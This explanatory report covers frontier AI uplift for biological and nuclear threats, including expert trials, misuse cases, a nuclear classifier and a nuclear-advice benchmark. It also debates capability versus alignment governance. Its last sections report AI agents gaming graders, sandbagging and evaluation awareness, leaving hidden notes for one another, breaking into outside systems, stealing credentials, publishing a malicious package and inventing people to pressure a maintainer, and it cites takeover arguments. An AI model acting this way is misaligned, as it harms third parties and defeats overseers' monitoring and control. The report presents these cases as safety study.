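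In September, Anthropic reported a repeat of the exercise with Mythos 5.1, this time with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. The specialists did slightly better because they spotted technical problems that the model had missed, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs.

Anthropic also asks biologists and weapons-defence experts to develop attack scenarios with each model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model gave nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, and a 4 means it offered insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2, for saving an expert meaningful time and filling gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any model a 4. Experts who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 no higher.

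These experts repeatedly found that Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans and understated practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Some of its figures turned out to be guesses, and it rarely produced a new idea. Users who knew enough to question the model usually caught its errors, while others carried them into their plans. The same answers are therefore more likely to mislead a novice than a skilled team.

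In a separate trial with Mythos 5, five three-person teams each developed a catastrophic scenario. Every team included a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational experience and a heavy user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least uplift in acquiring and producing the biological agent. Reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one.

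The models look stronger on well-defined computational problems. In one test, Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. The participants had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform an unknown function, then design better ones. Mythos 5 beat the 90th-percentile human score on prediction, and one of its eight design attempts beat the best human. This skill is useful for making medicines and could be useful for making weapons, but designing a sequence is a small part of either job.

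Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It expected that, without safeguards, the model would speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of success. For known weapons, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic training, so it applied protections as if the model could.

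Nobody built or tested the designs from these exercises, so the judgements depend on experts reading plans. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the September decision, notes that Anthropic relies on evaluations that require a lot of human work. Such exercises are small because they are slow and expensive, so a few experts with different standards can change the result. One chemistry expert rated Mythos 5.1's help at 0, while two colleagues considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's.

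The newest results are similar. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's November system card on an exercise about viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Yet no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were. Graders estimated that it saved 15 working days, up from 8.4 with Opus 5.5. The June figures were higher, but they came from a different task, so the difference does not mean the models have become less useful.

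thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of replacing scarce experts, but doubts that these methods would reveal in advance when a model no longer does. Each result is only slightly better than the last, and Anthropic has not made clear what score would change its mind.

### Scientists in Anthropic's records

The people in these exercises were pretending to be attackers. In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which real researchers had used Claude for work that could also support biological weapons. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, and said it was not accusing them of intending harm.

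- One request was for help with a grant application to study chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. The proposal involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, at a military institute. Anthropic's filters blocked the request, which came through a platform used by dozens of life scientists. Claude later helped to edit some of the project's research papers.
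- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on stronger models kept this work on two older ones, and Anthropic judged that they had given limited, mostly clerical help.
- Opus 5 wrote a complete grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. It supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan.
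- Another researcher used Claude to build a collection of animal venom molecules and software to improve them. The stated purpose was to find painkillers and other medicines, but some of the molecules could paralyse.
- The last case involved redesigning toxins for a national research programme. The researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports deliberately vague.

Intent was hard to judge because the same experiment can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. In the orthopoxvirus project, the researchers wanted to know whether removing a gene would weaken the virus. Knowing which gene makes a virus dangerous is equally useful to someone who wants to keep it dangerous or make it more so.

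Scientists may work on a biological weapon without knowing it. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed that they were doing basic or defensive science, so a filter that looked for malicious intent in their questions would have found none. A person who openly asks for help with a weapon, on the other hand, is probably not very sophisticated.

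Anthropic therefore considered the questions alongside circumstances such as military connections, hidden locations and efforts to obscure the research. These circumstances justify investigation but are weak evidence of a weapons programme. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in the countries concerned, so any scientist there has to conceal their location to use it, whatever they are studying. Researchers may also be vague about unpublished work because they fear competitors. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

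The cases show that trained virologists will go to some trouble to get frontier models, but not how much the models improved their research, since these users already had expertise and, in some cases, laboratories. Finishing a grant application in an hour instead of several weeks saves time, but it brings a weapon closer only if writing was delaying the project. Anthropic treats the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers are using Claude for work with military potential, not as evidence of an imminent threat.

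### Sceptics and worried experts

Sceptics can argue that the Active Site trial was easier than a real attack in almost every way. The volunteers had a stocked laboratory, models without safety classifiers and no police to avoid. Hong and colleagues separated the tasks and simplified some of them, and the volunteers did not have to obtain materials, combine the stages into one project or spread the result. Even so, about 94% of the volunteers failed to complete the core sequence. If a model improves only the planning, an attacker still faces all the later obstacles, which Aum Shinrikyo failed to overcome with far more resources than a student has.

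They can add that test scores have been a poor guide to practical results. The same generation of models that more than tripled novices' accuracy on desk-based tasks did not measurably increase how often novices completed laboratory tasks. Anthropic also gives less weight to impressive test scores because it has seen models do worse in everyday work than in well-defined tests.

Worried experts reply that the trial measured last year's models over one summer. The group using AI was ahead at nearly every step, and a determined attacker could keep trying for longer than eight weeks. The models' wrong DNA sequences caused much of the difficulty, and newer models make fewer such mistakes. Better robots would also reduce the need for practical skill.

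*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Such people far outnumber leading virologists. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but their volunteers were all near-beginners, so the trial hardly tested the idea.

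Safeguards may not stop such users either. In the computer-based study, which used models from 2025, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication of trouble getting past the models' protections. However, participants who didn't mention a refusal may still have met one. Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, so the figure may be too high for ordinary users.

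Much of the disagreement is over the baseline, meaning the chance that an attack would succeed without AI. Suppose that 100 novices a year tried to cause a pandemic, that each had a baseline chance of one in 100,000, and that each success would kill a million people. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely, it would add 400 expected deaths a year. With a baseline of one in ten million, it would add four. The trials estimate the ratio, but nobody has measured the baseline for a real attack, and no experiment could do so ethically.

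The evidence favours the sceptics on novices using mid-2025 models, since the one large laboratory trial makes it unlikely that these models help them dramatically. Worried experts have a stronger case about skilled teams. The evidence for this comes from small exercises without proper controls, but specialists, who can recognise a bad answer, repeatedly found that the models saved them time and filled gaps in their knowledge. It is still unknown how much current models help novices in a laboratory. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials of more capable models, but if as few people finish as did at Active Site, a trial would need several hundred participants to detect even a doubling of the completion rate.

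## How much do frontier models add to nuclear threats?

Nuclear threats include four dangers. A state or group could build a nuclear weapon. Attackers could sabotage a nuclear site or steal material from it. They could also use a radiological device, or "dirty bomb", to spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Finally, AI could affect how nuclear-armed governments decide whether to threaten or use their weapons. Uplift is the right measure for the first three dangers, where a model might help an attacker. The fourth may involve only an official asking for advice, so the model's behavior is what matters there.

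### Material is harder to get than knowledge

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, usually highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing this material takes large, expensive plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors civilian material with inspections, seals and cameras. A group without a state's resources would have to steal the material or buy it from someone who had stolen it.

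The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), which describes workshops that this industry body of AI companies held with nuclear security experts in 2025, identifies access to high-quality material, rather than hazardous knowledge, as an attacker's main bottleneck. In biology, knowledge and practice make up much of the barrier, because a person with the right skills can grow a large amount of a pathogen from a tiny sample. Uranium can't be grown from a sample, so an attacker has to obtain enough of it, however good the advice. It is also difficult to name nuclear facts that are dangerous by themselves, as some facts in biology and chemistry are.

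Suppose a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting enough material and, if it does, a 1 in 10 chance of turning it into a working weapon. Its overall chance is 1 in 100,000. Perfect advice on building the weapon could raise that to 1 in 10,000 but no higher. A tenfold increase would matter a great deal for a weapon that could kill 100,000 people. But guards or inspectors who halve the chance of getting the material also halve the overall chance, however good the advice is.

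### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known evidence on nuclear knowledge comes from an experiment that began in the spring of 1964, when only four countries had tested nuclear weapons. The American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, wanted to know how easily another country, the "Nth country", could design a weapon. It hired three physicists, D.A. Dobson, D.N. Pipkorn and R.W. Selden, who had recently finished their doctorates. They had little or no experience with nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The laboratory gave them basic computing and technical support but no secret information.

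The project ended in April 1967 after about three person-years of work. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon, according to the National Security Archive, which has published the declassified records.

The three physicists produced a plausible weapon design on paper decades before the web, without secret documents or an experienced weapon designer. Any government that can afford to make fissile material can also hire a team of that size. A model that explains the same public physics might have saved the physicists months, but it would not have given them an ability they lacked.

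However, the physicists only had to design a weapon, not make or acquire fissile material, manufacture parts or test the weapon. They also had doctorates, so their success shows little about what amateurs could do, with or without a model. Livermore's own experts judged the design, and much of the record is still secret, so outsiders can't check how close it came to a weapon that would work.

A newer study, Amazon's trial of written plots described earlier, found no material uplift for nuclear plots among people with little training. It did not study trained teams, so it doesn't rule out help for them.

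### Hiding a weapons programme, and finding one

An AI that gives engineering advice is more useful to a state than to a terrorist group, because a state can make its own fissile material. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that AI may help with uranium enrichment, reactor modelling and the processing of used fuel. Combined with modern manufacturing tools, it might let a state make parts that export controls would stop it from buying. AI may also reduce the need for tacit knowledge. A model that is good at the mathematics, coding and science that customers pay for will have some of the skills needed for this work, even if no company trains it for that purpose.

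One reason for doubt, which Allison and Herzog attribute to the political scientist Montgomery, is that states often struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes. Complexity, a lack of practical skill and weak institutions have slowed them in the past. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is already so widespread that most states have people who can use it. That answers only part of the objection, because a state with people who can use AI still needs engineers who can keep an enrichment plant's delicate machinery running for years.

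Monitoring has long concentrated on the production of fissile material, because enrichment and reprocessing produce emissions that inspectors can detect or need buildings that are visible in satellite images. The final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory. If AI made production easier to hide, governments would lose their main warning.

AI also helps detect secret nuclear programmes. Analysts use it to search satellite images for unusual activity, and intelligence agencies use it to find suspicious purchases in trade, shipping and financial records. The organisation preparing to enforce the ban on nuclear tests uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, and the IAEA is applying AI to remote monitoring. But states can disguise the signs these systems are designed to detect, so automatic detection remains difficult.

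Allison and Herzog compare the two sides with a simple index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t).

The "relative advantage index" (RAI) is a state's ability to avoid detection (P) minus the rest of the world's ability to detect it (D) at a given time. A positive RAI favours the state that is hiding something. The index starts at −30, with P at 20 and D at 50, because most specialists think that detectors are ahead today. P is projected to grow quickly at first and then level off, while D is projected to rise in jumps after crises, as it did when the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 led to broader powers for inspectors.

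With those starting values, if P doubled every two years, it would overtake D after about two years and eight months. A single improvement that raised D from 50 to 75 would delay this by only 14 months. But if P doubled every ten years, D would stay ahead for about 13 years even with no improvement in detection. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate, and nobody has measured how fast AI is helping states evade detection. Allison and Herzog present the index as a way to organise the argument, not as a forecast.

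The balance between hiding and detection also affects which route a state chooses. If detection is strong, a state may prefer "hedging", building up a legal civilian programme while putting off the decision to make a weapon. If hiding becomes easier, it may start a secret programme. A sudden improvement in detection could lead a state with a secret programme to stop, or to rush to finish before anyone intervened.

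### Theft and sabotage

The experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted thought the two most severe outcomes at civilian sites were the theft of enough material for a nuclear device and sabotage that releases a large amount of radiation. They thought AI was more likely to speed up existing threats than to create new ones.

A model could help an attacker prepare by combining scattered public information about a site. Civilian nuclear operators publish a lot about safety and operations. This openness is riskier when a model can read all the documents and infer what they leave out than it was when people had to request them and read them one at a time. A model could also compare plans of attack, or write convincing false messages to deceive staff and identify employees who might help from inside.

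Nuclear sites use several independent barriers, an approach called defence in depth. Cameras and network monitoring detect an intruder, locked areas slow the intruder down, and guards respond. Operators separate critical control systems from outside networks and protect the most dangerous material most heavily. An intruder with a 10% chance of passing each of four barriers has a 0.01% chance of passing all four, if the barriers are independent. If help from a model doubled the chance at each barrier, the chance of passing all four would rise sixteenfold, to 0.16%. A recruited employee could be a greater threat, since one person with the right access may get past several barriers at once.

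AI agents have completed a simulated attack on an industrial plant, as an earlier section described. But that plant had no armed guards, and removing guarded material from a vault requires more than breaking into a computer. Sabotage, however, might not require anyone to enter the site.

These findings come from workshops, not experiments. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that it may be better to focus on testing and strengthening the sites' security than on models' capabilities. This follows from the importance of physical access, but the AI companies in the Forum also have an interest in that conclusion. The Forum also discusses measures for developers, such as removing certain information from models or flagging suspicious requests, but is uncertain which industry is best placed to act.

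### Radiological devices

Hospitals and industry use radioactive sources, so the material for a dirty bomb is more common than fissile material. It is still not easy to use, because governments license strong sources, detectors can reveal them, and their radiation endangers anyone who handles them.

When the material is easier to find, lack of knowledge is a larger part of what stops a plot. This may explain why only the radiological plots in Amazon's trial showed meaningful uplift. But few past plotters got as far as using a radiological agent.

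Most dirty bombs would do far less harm than a nuclear explosion, so whether they count as a severe risk depends on the definition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Cleaning up a contaminated city centre could cost more than $1 billion but far less than hundreds of billions.

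### Tests that need a government

A company can hire virologists to check a model's answers about viruses, but many of the correct answers about nuclear weapons are secret. Its staff may not be able to tell whether an answer contains important secret information or is made up, and even confirming that an answer is right would reveal the secret.

For this reason Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. In April 2024 the agency began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). It later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The partnership shows that a government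 can test for nuclear risk, but little of what the agency found is public, so outsiders get no estimate of that risk from it.

After a year of tests, the partners began to build a classifier. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate possible weapons work from ordinary questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept its secrecy level low enough for Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, tested it on artificial prompts, and gave the results to NNSA, which checked the labels and suggested improvements. Using artificial prompts meant that neither side had to share secrets or users' conversations. Anthropic generated more than 300 of these prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

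Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Those figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were dangerous, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones if there were 300 in total. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of flagging none of 80.

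A small error rate matters because real attempts are rare. Among 100,000 harmless conversations and ten dangerous ones, a 1% error rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms while detecting nine or ten real cases. Anthropic saw false alarms when it applied the classifier to a share of real conversations. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. They were using deliberately suspicious prompts, so this is weaker evidence that the classifier would detect a careful attacker.

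Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon security theatre. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that this is too simple, since the three physicists had no access to secrets either and still produced a credible design. But they did so without an AI model, which supports her broader doubt about how much a model adds. The classifier may be more useful for flagging people who ask about nuclear weapons than for withholding information from them.

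Public records of misuse include no clear nuclear case so far. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists the seven kinds of harm in Anthropic's September report, which include conventional weapons and biological misuse but not nuclear weapons. The report covers only selected cases that Anthropic detected, so it can't rule out attempts at nuclear misuse.

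The arrangement with NNSA also depends on Anthropic and the government staying on good terms. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a contract dispute, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* reported that President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and that the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic.

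OpenAI has run the tests it can without secret information. In 2024, it had nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics question a version of its o1 model that had no refusal training. It also tested o1 on 222 multiple-choice questions about nuclear engineering and reported that o1 beat the older GPT-4o by 20%. Like other exams, this one did not measure uplift.

OpenAI's 2025 framework put nuclear and radiological risks in a research category, below the "tracked" categories that have fixed thresholds. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to undo. The company doesn't say which of these conditions nuclear risk failed, but measurement is an obvious problem. If a model showed a meaningful ability to add to these risks, OpenAI planned to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the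 US government.

That position has changed little. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the earlier framework remained the foundation of its approach. Its newer framework includes nuclear and radiological attacks in its definition of CBRN risk, but the descriptions of its two higher risk tiers mention only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI attributes this omission partly to the physical barriers, and adds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

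### The model as adviser

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still write the intelligence summary or the list of options that a leader reads before deciding. Secure vaults and scarce uranium don't protect against this risk, because the government already has the weapons and the user is authorised to use the model.

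Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested how models answer such questions. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios with no correct answers: 76 about escalation in a crisis and 25 each about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to seek nuclear weapons. The researchers put different real countries in the same situations and, in the escalation scenarios, sometimes added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. Eight models each answered the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, with the options in random order.

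In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, made by Z.ai. Nearly all of these were threats. Claude never recommended using a nuclear weapon. Gemini did so most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

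The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again:

| Model | Same answer all five times | Nuclear in some runs, non-nuclear in others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

An official who asks a model only once will not see how its advice varies. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, two officials who each ask once have about a one in three chance of getting conflicting advice. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

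The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the added sentences did. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. The sentences about survival and a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for only three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about four points each for GPT and GLM. Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences between countries bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

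A model's behavior in a crisis also did not reliably predict its other advice. Almost every answer advised against seeking nuclear weapons. Yet GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time, and Claude, among the least forceful models in a crisis, declined more often than most. The format may have inflated these rates, since the only choices were to cooperate or not. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

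Earlier simulations looked more alarming. In one by Payne, which Jensen and colleagues summarise, models led opposing states through a crisis over many turns, and the norm against nuclear use did not restrain them. They sometimes reduced the violence under pressure, but never made concessions or withdrew. The benchmark's low rate of nuclear use is only partly reassuring, because a single multiple-choice question can't show how a crisis escalates over many turns.

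These are questions of propensity, because a model that can list every option correctly may still recommend threats too often. But recommending a nuclear threat is not in itself a sign of misalignment, since a government may want advice that follows its declared policy, and experts disagree about what that policy requires in a particular crisis. A model that changes its answer when someone repeats the question is easier to fault, though this looks more like unreliability than a hidden aim.

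Jensen and colleagues had no answers from human experts to compare with the models', so the benchmark can't show whether a model would give worse advice than the staff it might assist. It also tested models that have since been replaced, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and tested them without the documents and instructions that a defence ministry would add. A ministry would have to test its own configured system many times to learn how often it recommends a nuclear threat.

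## Can capability be governed without settling whether a model is aligned?

No developer can yet show that a frontier model will always act as intended. Companies and governments still have to decide whether to release each new model, who may use it, and how much work to give it. People disagree about whether evidence of what the model can do is enough for those decisions.

### Three positions

One argument for putting capability first is that it can be measured. A tester can count how many simulated networks a model takes over, and another tester can repeat the count. The result matters whether the danger comes from a criminal using the model or from the model itself being misaligned. A government that acts on capability can require protections before anything goes wrong, without working out what the model's aims are or whether it has any. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of what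 the model could do, even though it judged the model better aligned than its predecessors.

The case for putting alignment first is that a capable model with the wrong aims can do harm without an attacker. Passwords, guards and police keep most criminals out, but the developer's own staff give the model access. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes heavy use of Mythos Preview inside the company, for coding and other work, and considers how a model with such access might tamper with safety research or plant flaws in software. A developer also runs many copies of one model, so all of them share any fault in its aims, while criminals have to recruit accomplices one at a time.

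Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US institute who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, makes an urgent version of this argument in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, a risk that screening users for criminals would not reduce.

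Supporters of assessing capability and alignment together reply that harm requires both a capability and something that leads to its use. Anthropic's risk update follows this logic, estimating separately how likely a model is to attempt a harmful action and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. Many protections also work against both misuse and misalignment. A monitor that blocks an attack, for example, works the same way whether a person or the model started it. The drawback is that every decision then depends partly on evidence about alignment, which is weaker than evidence about capability.

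### A refusal is behaviour

A model that refuses to write malware is usually still able to write it, so any protection that relies on refusals depends on how the model tends to behave.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows how alignment and protection against misuse can fail together. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments that were open to reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations. Learning to put the score first had weakened the model's protection against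 misuse, even though nobody had trained it to help terrorists.

Other protections are external to the model, such as classifiers and limits on who can use it. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the break-ins its models carried out during tests. OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure in one test by more than a hundredfold. Some of that protection still depends on the model's behaviour, since written instructions work only if the model follows them.

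For open-weight models, the capability-first view is close to right about misuse. Users can remove the refusals, so a model's good behaviour at release is weak evidence of what a criminal will get from it.

### A test score assumes that the model tries

A model might sandbag, performing below its real ability, because someone trained or instructed it to, or because a poor result would bring fewer restrictions. A model has evaluation awareness if it recognises or suspects that it is being tested. If it also sandbags, it could look harmless to its testers and show its full ability later.

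Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. When AISI examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This does not show that the model was sure it was being tested, or that it behaved differently as a result.

A reassuring test result can be much weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose a tester watches 1,000 runs and sees no harmful action. Normally, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate of harmful actions is below 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, and might have behaved better for that reason, only the other 40 are informative. From those 40, the tester could conclude with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 7%.

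Anthropic uses a stricter measure than AISI's, the share of test conversations in which tools for reading the model's internal activity link test awareness to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that this share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three recent models, and objects that the company gives little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

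It isn't obvious whether models behave better or worse in tests than in real use. In a study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about how they were being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they didn't accurately predict rates of behavior. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company, and whether models could tell such a simulation from real use.

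These are mostly tests of alignment. A hacking exercise is openly a test, so the main question is whether the model has a reason to do badly. In the summer of 2026, the visible problem was instead that OpenAI's agents tried so hard to score well that they broke into other companies. Most of the agents already had the correct answers by cheating. The grader checked only the answer, so cheating would have counted as hacking skill.

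Evaluators cannot rely on a model's own account of how it got its score. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Researchers are also still working out how to detect deliberate underperformance, and AISI published a comparison of ten methods in December 2025.

A capability score can therefore be too low or too high because of how the model behaves. A tester can check a success by examining how the model achieved it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the tester has to argue that the model was trying. Capability tests can support restricting a model without much evidence about its alignment, but relaxing restrictions requires more of that evidence.

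### Better aligned, and a greater risk

In April 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model so far by essentially every available measure, but also the model with the greatest alignment-related risk. It rated the overall risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models".

The two judgements are compatible because expected harm depends on more than how often a model misbehaves. Suppose a company gives an older model a million tasks a year, the model causes a harmful failure in one of every 100,000, and each failure costs $1 million. The expected loss is $10 million. A newer model fails ten times less often, but the company gives it five times as many tasks, and each failure does ten times the damage. Compared with the older model, the risk is

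0.1 × 5 × 10 = 5 times as great.

The newer model causes five failures instead of ten, and they cost $50 million. It would have to fail one-fiftieth as often as the old one to keep the risk the same.

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has published real ones for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic describes each of the changes. Its staff used the model more autonomously than any before it, and the model's skill in software and security made it better at working around restrictions. Anthropic had seen it take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions had in rare cases concealed what they did. The company found no sign of a hidden long-term goal. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that the possible harm from an agent's error also grows with the agent's access.

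People give more work to an assistant they trust, so good behaviour can increase the number of tasks it is given. A developer that improves alignment and then removes human supervision may end up with more risk than before. An alignment test alone would miss the added tasks and the loss of supervision, but a capability test cannot replace it because it would miss the fall in the failure rate.

### Attacks that nobody requested

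Before 2026, the idea that an agent might use a dangerous capability without being asked rested mainly on theory and staged tests. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that agents had done so against real targets.

OpenAI had meant to measure how well several models, working in isolation and with fewer safeguards than its public products, could exploit software flaws. Most of the agents ran on a research model that it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, during training, when agents that were supposed to work separately started leaving notes for one another in an internal service for installing software. They also found a way to reach the internet through that service.

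An internal team noticed some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people who dealt with it did not understand what the notes meant. They rebuilt the service, which erased the notes, and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent looking for answers elsewhere first took control of an application hosted by the cloud company Modal. Agents then used exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data. Between 13 and 19 July, they also gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

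Many continued even though they had found the right answer days earlier, because they had read that the grader would check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

One agent wrote that it should not harm outside systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Others declined to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. Christiano argues that the episode followed almost the same path as an attempted takeover would, though the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take control. The agents' quarrels and refusals also suggest that they had no single plan. The problem extended beyond one model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in a separate run, a model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra used a key left behind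 by earlier agents to give itself administrator rights.

OpenAI locked away the research model, paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning during training and tests in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI calculated that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

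The exercise that Anthropic's models carried out against fictional companies was online by mistake, so they did not need to break out of it. In the most serious incident, Opus 4.7 took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The third model scanned about 9,000 targets before it found the one it broke into.

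By the end of August, Anthropic had described two alignment failures in these incidents, in addition to the operational one. One was motivated reasoning, since the models may have interpreted signs of a real target in whatever way let them continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic paused its cyber tests and built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempts to escape before they run. It also asked outside testers to check that every task has a solution, and to tell a model "You should not access the internet" rather than that it has no access.

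The third set of attacks happened at AISI, which had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI catalogued 19 unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people who pressed the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert. It has since been tightening its controls on internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run.

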